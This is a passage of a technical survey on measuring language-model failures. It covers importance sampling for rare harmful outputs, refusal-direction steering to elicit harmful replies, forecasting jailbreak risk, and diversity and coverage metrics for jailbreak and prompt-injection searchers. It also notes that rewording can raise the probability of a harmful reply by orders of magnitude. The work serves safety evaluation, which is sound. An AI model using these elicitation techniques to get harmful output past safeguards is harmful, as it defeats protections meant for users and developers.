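Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that training a proposal to produce more failures can concentrate it on the few that are easiest to find, much as reward maximization narrows a red-teaming searcher. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. It falls when a few draws dominate the estimate. In the example, it is the full 1,000 whenever the draws miss mode B, so the check gives its best result when the estimate is too low.

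A proposal that covers both modes solves the problem even if its proportions are wrong. If half the draws came from each mode, the weights would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶, and 1,000 draws would give a standard error of about 1.3%. A developer could get such a proposal by pooling draws from several searchers and weighting each draw x by p(x) divided by the searchers' average probability for x. A mode that one searcher rarely or never produces then adds little error if another produces it often.

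### Four estimators on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on language models small enough to check by brute force. The models had one, two or four layers and always output their highest-scoring next token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random English words, Spanish tokens and fragments of Python code. A model "failed" if it output a particular target token.

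The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Random sampling with that many runs would almost never produce any of these tokens.

Both importance-sampling methods use a Boltzmann posterior as the proposal:

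π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T).

This is the KL-penalized optimum again, with p as the reference model, a score s as the reward and the temperature T in place of β. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each input position separately. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens raise the target token's score on average, and favors those tokens. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the target token's score to evaluate whole inputs, which it explores with a random walk that changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

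The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without searching for an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations, the lists of numbers it uses to calculate token scores. It splits each list into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target's score would reach the highest score.

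The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. The "Constant" entry represents random sampling and gives the same well-chosen answer for every target token.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. MHIS was the best method on the larger two, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them. But the ranking varied between input distributions. For example, QLD did better than MHIS on Spanish tokens with the four-layer model.

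### A re-evaluation that reversed the ranking

The loss in that comparison was r − log r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens whenever importance sampling finds no input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that turned zeros into a small positive number. They fitted the formula to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

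Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate e, their loss is based on the integral from q to e of

(t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. When α is 1.5, the loss penalizes estimates ten times too high and ten times too low about equally. When α is 2, it is close to the original loss and penalizes underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

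They added their own method, GA-AMLS, which searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these to restore the original number, moves each copy in small random steps that stay within the cutoff distance from the target, and repeats the process. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the estimate, so an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds. The random steps follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

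The next table gives the average losses with α at 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now came last, because many of its estimates for the rarest tokens were zero. It was still last with α at 2, but QLD beat GA-AMLS on every model. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps its score when underestimates are penalized heavily. A developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer QLD, and one who wants to avoid false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

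How much worse importance sampling performs depends on ε. Under Parulekar and Liu's formula with α at 1.5, a zero estimate for a one-in-a-million event has a loss of about 1,065, while a tenfold error has a loss of about 3, so a few zeros can outweigh hundreds of reasonable estimates. When the researchers tried larger values of ε, the importance-sampling losses fell steeply. ITGIS even had the lowest loss on one input distribution with the two-layer model. But a heavy penalty for zeros is reasonable, because a developer who sees a zero learns almost nothing about how rare the failure is.

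The advantage of GA-AMLS over QLD is less certain. The true probabilities are themselves estimates, and those for the rarest tokens are based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token.

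### Harmful replies to a single prompt

In those experiments, the input was random and determined the model's response. A deployed language model usually samples its replies, so researchers can also estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt. Parulekar and Liu cite one such method, which uses activation steering to change a model's behavior by adding or removing a direction in its activations.

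Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer when the model gave its most likely reply, but 74% drew at least one when it sampled 10,000 replies to each.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer replies, researchers partly removed the direction associated with refusals from the model. The steered model complies more often, so they sampled replies from it and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. The steered model can also write only the opening, with the original model writing the rest. The probabilities for the rest then cancel, so the weights vary less.

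Another option is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, which keeps every reply of the original model possible. This guarantee is weak, because if the original model supplies 10% of the mixture, a 50-token reply could be up to 10⁵⁰ times less likely under the mixture than under the original model.

Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. They also found that ordinary rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 0.0015. The lower figure could be correct, or the steered model could have missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to comply. The accuracy check can't show which is true, because it used 10,000 ordinary replies per request and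 excluded requests for which none was harmful.

Yang and colleagues tested estimates for much rarer events against known probabilities. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it moved from the original. The training needs a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, but no examples of the event. The tests covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model.

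The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting training, for events rarer than one in ten million that depended on whether certain tokens appeared. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. Importance sampling can therefore estimate very low probabilities, at least on small models and with a helpful score to guide the search.

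A developer also needs to know how these probabilities add up over the prompts that users send. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often behaviors occur by simulating deployment, but this estimate is imprecise when a behavior is rare enough. The paper's own method estimates how often prompts from a reference distribution cause severe resource consumption, and it was tested on models that included two frontier models.

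### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from untested queries by extrapolating from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, suggests how those values grow as the sample gets larger.

The method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P). If the high scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, then

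log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score of the most dangerous of n queries, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Making the sample ten times larger shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

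In the main test, a language model generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological dangers. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, so they did not count replies that gave the same dangerous information in other words. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that searched sampled replies for keywords.

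The forecasts can also help choose which model to search with. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model that could write many queries with an expensive one that could write fewer, and forecast which would find the query with the highest elicitation probability. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

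The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which importance sampling can provide with less compute. Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the chance that at least one of the remaining requests would exceed a given level of risk.

### Failures nobody has sampled

Random sampling from real use assumes the least about unseen failures. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, whatever the failures look like. Ruling out a failure as rare as mode B would take about 10 million trials.

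In importance sampling, a failure that is never sampled adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the proposal produces every failure that contributes much to the total. Comparing estimates from two independently trained proposals partly tests whether it does. If the estimates differ by more than their apparent errors can explain, at least one proposal has probably missed something, but even if they agree, both may have missed the same mode.

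The activation methods can assign a probability to an output that nobody has managed to produce. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

QLD similarly assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent. More samples improved its estimates only up to a point, which suggests that the assumption is wrong for these models. GA-AMLS instead assumes that its fitted distribution describes rare activations as well as common ones. In a small test with 12 target tokens on the hardest input distribution, 8% of its estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That share rose to 92% when Parulekar and Liu replaced the fitted distribution with a bell curve, which makes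 extreme values rarer. GA-AMLS can also count activations that no actual input would produce.

Forecasting assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the most dangerous ones continue the trend in the test set. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always causes a failure, and the model is otherwise safe. A test of 1,000 queries would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and the ten highest scores would then not reflect the failure. A million deployment queries would contain the phrase about ten times.

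A search that optimizes for failures might find the phrase. But Jones and colleagues note that such searches can also find failures too rare to matter. They can miss common failures too, by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a solution that isn't the best. Jones and colleagues suggest using both approaches because the two rest on different assumptions.

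## How diversity and coverage are measured

Comparing search methods requires a measure of how many different failures each one finds, and common measures can rank the methods differently on the same prompts. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, Jailbreak-R1 had the larger average embedding distance, Stable-GFlowNet had more clusters of successful prompts, and both covered seven hazard categories.

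### Embedding distance

The distance between two prompts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to one when the texts are unrelated.

Yun and colleagues found that prompts can be far apart in embedding distance and still fall into one hazard category. The GFlowNet and PPO with novelty both had relatively high embedding distances, but each method's printed prompts belonged to a single category. Wang and colleagues also warn that rewarding embedding distance may not produce a variety of attack styles or risk categories.

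Attack length also affects measured diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the average distance between attacks on the same request before training was about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest third. Attacks grew longer during training, so some of the apparent loss of diversity came from length. Comparing only pairs of similar length reduced the measured loss from 37–39% to 28–32%.

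Embedding distance can also miss differences in strategy. The three training runs in that experiment ended with nearly the same average distance between embeddings. But when an automatic labeler sorted the successful attacks into seven strategies, one of them, presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. A developer would get a much wider range of attacks from the second run.

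### Distance between hazard categories

Yun and colleagues propose categorical distance instead. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories or to a twelfth category for harmless prompts. Two prompts have a distance of one if their categories differ and zero if they match. The average over all pairs is therefore Simpson's index, the chance that two random prompts differ in category:

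1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the share of prompts in category k. With 12 categories, it can't exceed about 0.92.

The result depends heavily on the classifier's list of categories. Llama Guard 2 puts fraud, arson, drug offenses and hacking in one category, non-violent crimes, so a searcher that found all four would score zero. The categories also describe subjects rather than how prompts cause failures. Active Attacks prints six prompts, each from a different category, but three of them ask whether some attitude or desire is wrong. A developer might regard these three as one fault.

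Harmless prompts can raise the score too. If half of a searcher's prompts concern privacy and the other half are harmless, its categorical distance is 0.5, the same as for a searcher that succeeds equally often in two hazard categories. Yun and colleagues plot the distance against the success rate, which makes such cases easier to notice. But the same classifier supplies both the categories and the reward, so one classification mistake can affect both axes.

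Classifiers can also confuse categories. Kwon and colleagues found that the classifier labeled no attacks from any method as sexual crimes. They believe it usually labeled such attacks as violent crimes, so an empty category doesn't necessarily mean that a search missed that kind of attack.

Even with perfect labels, the formula gives little weight to rare categories. Suppose each exploit has its own category. A searcher that divides its prompts equally between two exploits scores 0.5. A searcher that uses one exploit for 90% of its prompts and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others scores only 0.19, although it has found 101 exploits. Shannon entropy gives rare categories more weight, so the second searcher scores higher, with 0.79 against 0.69 for the first. *ASPIRE* reports both measures separately for the consequence of an attack, the method of injection and the place where the attacker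 hides the instructions.

### Counting clusters

Kwon and colleagues group prompts by greedy clustering. The usual version of this algorithm takes the prompts one at a time. Each prompt joins an existing cluster if it is similar enough to the prompt that started that cluster, and otherwise starts a new one. Kwon and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.7.

A higher threshold produces more clusters, because prompts must be more alike to share one. Kwon and colleagues found that cluster counts for most baselines soon leveled off as the threshold rose, while those for both GFlowNets kept growing. They attribute the leveling off to a limited set of attack templates. For Jailbreak-R1, a simpler explanation is that its count had almost no room to grow, since its 79 successes in one trial already formed 78 clusters at a threshold of 0.7. Stable-GFlowNet had 976 successes in 107 clusters,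 so a stricter threshold could keep splitting those clusters even if they contained only rewordings.

The clusters also depend on the choice of algorithm. The table shows the clusters that three algorithms found in the same successful prompts. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups and can leave isolated prompts out, while Louvain groups prompts using a network of similarities.

| Method | Successes | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
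|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks first with every clustering algorithm, so its lead doesn't depend on greedy clustering. But Jailbreak-R1 has five times as many clusters as the earlier GFlowNet with two of the algorithms and fewer than half as many with HDBSCAN, which gives a low count to a searcher whose successes are all different.

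A cluster count depends on success rate as well as variety, so it can rank searchers misleadingly. Suppose three searchers each write 1,000 prompts. Each uses its kinds of attack equally often, and the clustering identifies the kinds perfectly.

| Searcher | Kinds of attack | Success rate | Expected clusters in 1,000 prompts | Expected clusters in 50 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 40 |
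| B | 100 | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 90% | 50 | 32 |

A and B are equally varied, but B has far fewer clusters because it seldom succeeds. B even has fewer clusters than C, which has half as many kinds of attack. Comparing equal numbers of successes removes the effect of success rate. The count per 1,000 prompts reflects both variety and success rate, but it is still useful to a developer who can run only 1,000 prompts.

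*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes such a comparison for prompt injection. Its searcher works through a published list of 34 injection techniques, and the paper counts how many of these produced at least one success. Across all successes, AutoPI covered 31 techniques, compared with 22 for PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies, and 21 for Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with RL. With 98 successes each, they averaged 22.9, 20.4 and 16.5 techniques respectively, so AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

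When each method had only eight successes, AutoPI covered the fewest techniques on the list. In these small samples, a typical PIMiner injection combined about five techniques, while a typical AutoPI injection combined fewer than two, so a few PIMiner successes covered more of the list. AutoPI took the lead at about 60 successes, so a ranking at one sample size may not hold at another.

AutoPI also uses the same list of techniques to write its attacks and to measure coverage, which could favor it. Damianakis and Psounis labeled every attack from its text alone, regardless of which technique it was meant to use, and repeated the comparison with embeddings instead of the list. Across all test scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another. On the scenarios that a standard injection couldn't break, AutoPI beat PIMiner with both embedding models.

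A technique counts as covered after a single success, so coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly the search explored it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general search had evidently not fully explored that technique.

### What the cross-attack test measures

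The cross-attack test doesn't need embeddings, thresholds or lists of categories, and it measures a practical benefit to the developer. But it doesn't count failure modes. Suppose method A has found ten failure modes and method B has found one different one. If training on one failure mode doesn't protect against the others, all of B's attacks succeed against the target trained on A's prompts, and all of A's attacks succeed against the target trained on B's. The two methods then get the same score, although A has found ten times as many failure modes.

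The number of training prompts affects the result. A failure mode that makes up 0.1% of a searcher's output contributes about one prompt to a set of 1,024, which may not be enough to teach the target anything. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten.

When a method found few successful prompts, Kwon and colleagues copied them until the training set had about 900. The set for Jailbreak-R1 had about 11 copies of each successful prompt. A developer could instead run the searcher 13 times as long and get about 1,000 different successes, so the test probably underestimates how much protection Jailbreak-R1's prompts could provide.

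Training procedures also differ between papers. Yun and colleagues trained the target for 200 steps on its own refusals. Kwon and colleagues used 150 steps and refusals from another model, and added harmful prompts from public collections. Both tested a GFlowNet against the same Qwen model after training it on that GFlowNet's prompts. The attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time in the first study and 4.7% in the second. Differences between the searchers and classifiers may also have contributed to the gap, but either way the two success rates aren't comparable.

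Excessive refusals can also inflate the results. Kwon and colleagues, like Yun and colleagues, checked only the target's general abilities. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.4% to about 60.1%.

### Estimating what a search has not found

Nobody knows how many failure modes a target model has, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited and the number of modes depends on how finely one divides the failures. But one can still estimate the probability that a searcher's next success will belong to a new cluster.

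The simplest estimate of a cluster's probability is its share of the sample. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that this leaves no probability for anything not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, corrects this. If f₁ clusters appear exactly once among n successes, the estimated chance that the next success is in a new cluster is f₁/n.

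If 1,000 successful outputs form 50 clusters, 12 of which contain only one output, about 1.2% of the searcher's next successes should fall in unseen clusters. A success picked at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 12 in 1,000 chance of belonging to a cluster that is absent from the other 999. The next success is compared with 1,000 earlier ones instead of 999, so its chance of falling in a new cluster is nearly the same.

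*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest likely error, which holds for any distribution if the samples are independent. For 1,000 successes and 95% confidence, that error is about 16 percentage points. The typical error would be much smaller, probably below one point in this example, but guaranteeing an error that small would require far more data.

The 1.2% is a probability, not the number of unseen clusters. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) distinguishes the two and points to Chao's lower bound for the number, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of clusters that appear twice. If six clusters appeared twice, the bound would be 12 unseen clusters, but there could be many more, each extremely rare.

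Clustering also affects these estimates. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by wording puts paraphrases in separate clusters. This creates more clusters with one member, which makes the estimate too high. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes fell into 78 clusters, so 77 of those clusters must have one member. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that 97% of further successes would fall into new clusters, whether or not they revealed new faults.

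The Good–Turing estimate also describes only the searcher that produced the samples. If a collapsed searcher produces the same exploit 1,000 times, no cluster appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero and the search looks complete. A low estimate means that running the same searcher for longer is unlikely to find new clusters, but it doesn't account for failures that the searcher can't reach. The estimate also assumes independent samples from a fixed source, so it doesn't apply directly to prompts collected while a searcher is still changing.

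The estimate is more useful when the inputs come from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to decide when a developer can stop testing. Its method draws tasks from the expected deployment distribution and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next output shows a new kind of failure. An ordinary confidence limit becomes unreliable if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as it is low enough, so this limit is designed to hold at all checks simultaneously. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on the standard Good–Turing estimate.

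Li and colleagues let developers choose what counts as new, as long as an exact repetition doesn't count and recording more failures can't make an old one new again. Among other options, they suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place wouldn't prevent it, which is especially practical for repair.

A second searcher can reveal some of what the first one missed. If searchers A and B worked independently, the share of B's findings that A also made would estimate the share of all failures that A found. In the experiments by Damianakis and Psounis, AutoPI's three rival attackers together covered 28 techniques, and AutoPI covered 25 of those, or 89%. All four attackers together covered the whole list of 34, so AutoPI's actual share was 31 of 34, or 91%. The estimate would usually be less accurate when the total number of failures is unknown. Searchers tend to find the same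 easy failures, and this overlap makes each search look more complete than it is.

### Tests with known failures

Researchers can directly measure recall, the share of existing failures that a search finds, only when they know which failures exist. Brute-force sampling makes this possible for some small systems, as with the simulated vehicles. Researchers can also plant failures, as in the test of auditing agents on a model trained to have a hidden goal. With only one planted goal, they can measure whether a search succeeds but not how many different failures it finds.

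Kwon and colleagues compared training methods on a simple test, a grid of 256 squares with four known peaks of reward. All the methods ended close to the correct distribution by an overall measure. Checking each peak separately showed that trajectory balance hadn't adequately explored one of them, an omission that barely showed in the overall score.

For language models, one could build a similar benchmark by training a target to fail in, say, 20 known ways and counting how many each searcher finds. To be useful, the benchmark would need planted failures that are neither too hard nor too easy to find. If a failure required three arbitrary tokens in a row, there would be about 10¹⁴ combinations to try and no reward for being close, so all searchers would probably miss it. If every failure appeared in response to ordinary requests, all searchers might find all of them. Even with failures of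 suitable difficulty, the results might not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

### Making comparisons fair

Methods should be compared using equal resources, but giving them equal numbers of attempts can be unfair when some need more computation per attempt. Damianakis and Psounis calculated that one attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI and between 2.9 and 14.5 with its rivals, including their training. Their main comparison of success rates gave each method the same total computation on the Qwen target, which allowed AutoPI 529 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32. Their coverage figures come from longer runs in which the rivals had more than an equal share of computation.

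Kwon and colleagues compare the methods on 1,024 final prompts each but don't count the prompts used in training. Judging from the settings, Stable-GFlowNet tried roughly 25,000 new prompts during training. Few-shot prompting has a success rate of 2.5%, so that many attempts would have produced more than 600 successes, compared with the 29 in the table above. The number of clusters they would form is unknown, but few-shot prompting with the extra attempts would be a more demanding baseline. A trained searcher has the advantage if the developer needs many more prompts afterward, because it only has to be trained once.

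Success rates can also have different definitions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. For the first attack, the reply to each request was chosen from 392, while the second attack had only one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialized attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

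Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. Later papers used the curiosity method's original weights on harder targets, and the comparison with Stable-GFlowNet seems to have left out the earlier GFlowNet's imitation stage. Researchers could guard against this by first reproducing a baseline's published result, then putting equal effort into tuning each method for the new target.

Results also vary between seeds, the random starting points of training runs. The best-known claim for Active Attacks rests on an average success rate of 31.28%, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs and a standard error of about 18 points. Averaging over four targets gives a steadier figure. When a searcher may collapse onto a different exploit in each run, the individual results are more informative than their average.

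Using the same scorer for every method doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful replies detected) × α + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each target. The same can happen with two search methods, for instance if one writes strange text that leads to confused replies.

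False positives can distort cluster counts even more. Suppose a searcher writes 1,024 varied prompts, all harmless, and the scorer wrongly flags 2% of the replies. About 20 prompts then count as successes, and because they all differ, they form about 20 clusters. Kwon and colleagues found fewer clusters, 18, for the earlier GFlowNet, which succeeded with 94% of its prompts.

A second classifier catches some of these errors, but people still need to check whether the replies are harmful and whether the clusters represent different faults. Requests in a test set can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a published test treated as forbidden political activity, and judged only one to be a clear violation of the policy the test was based on. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025)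 fixes the number of queries, has experts check a sample of the findings for false positives, and measures how often each failure recurs in independent trials.
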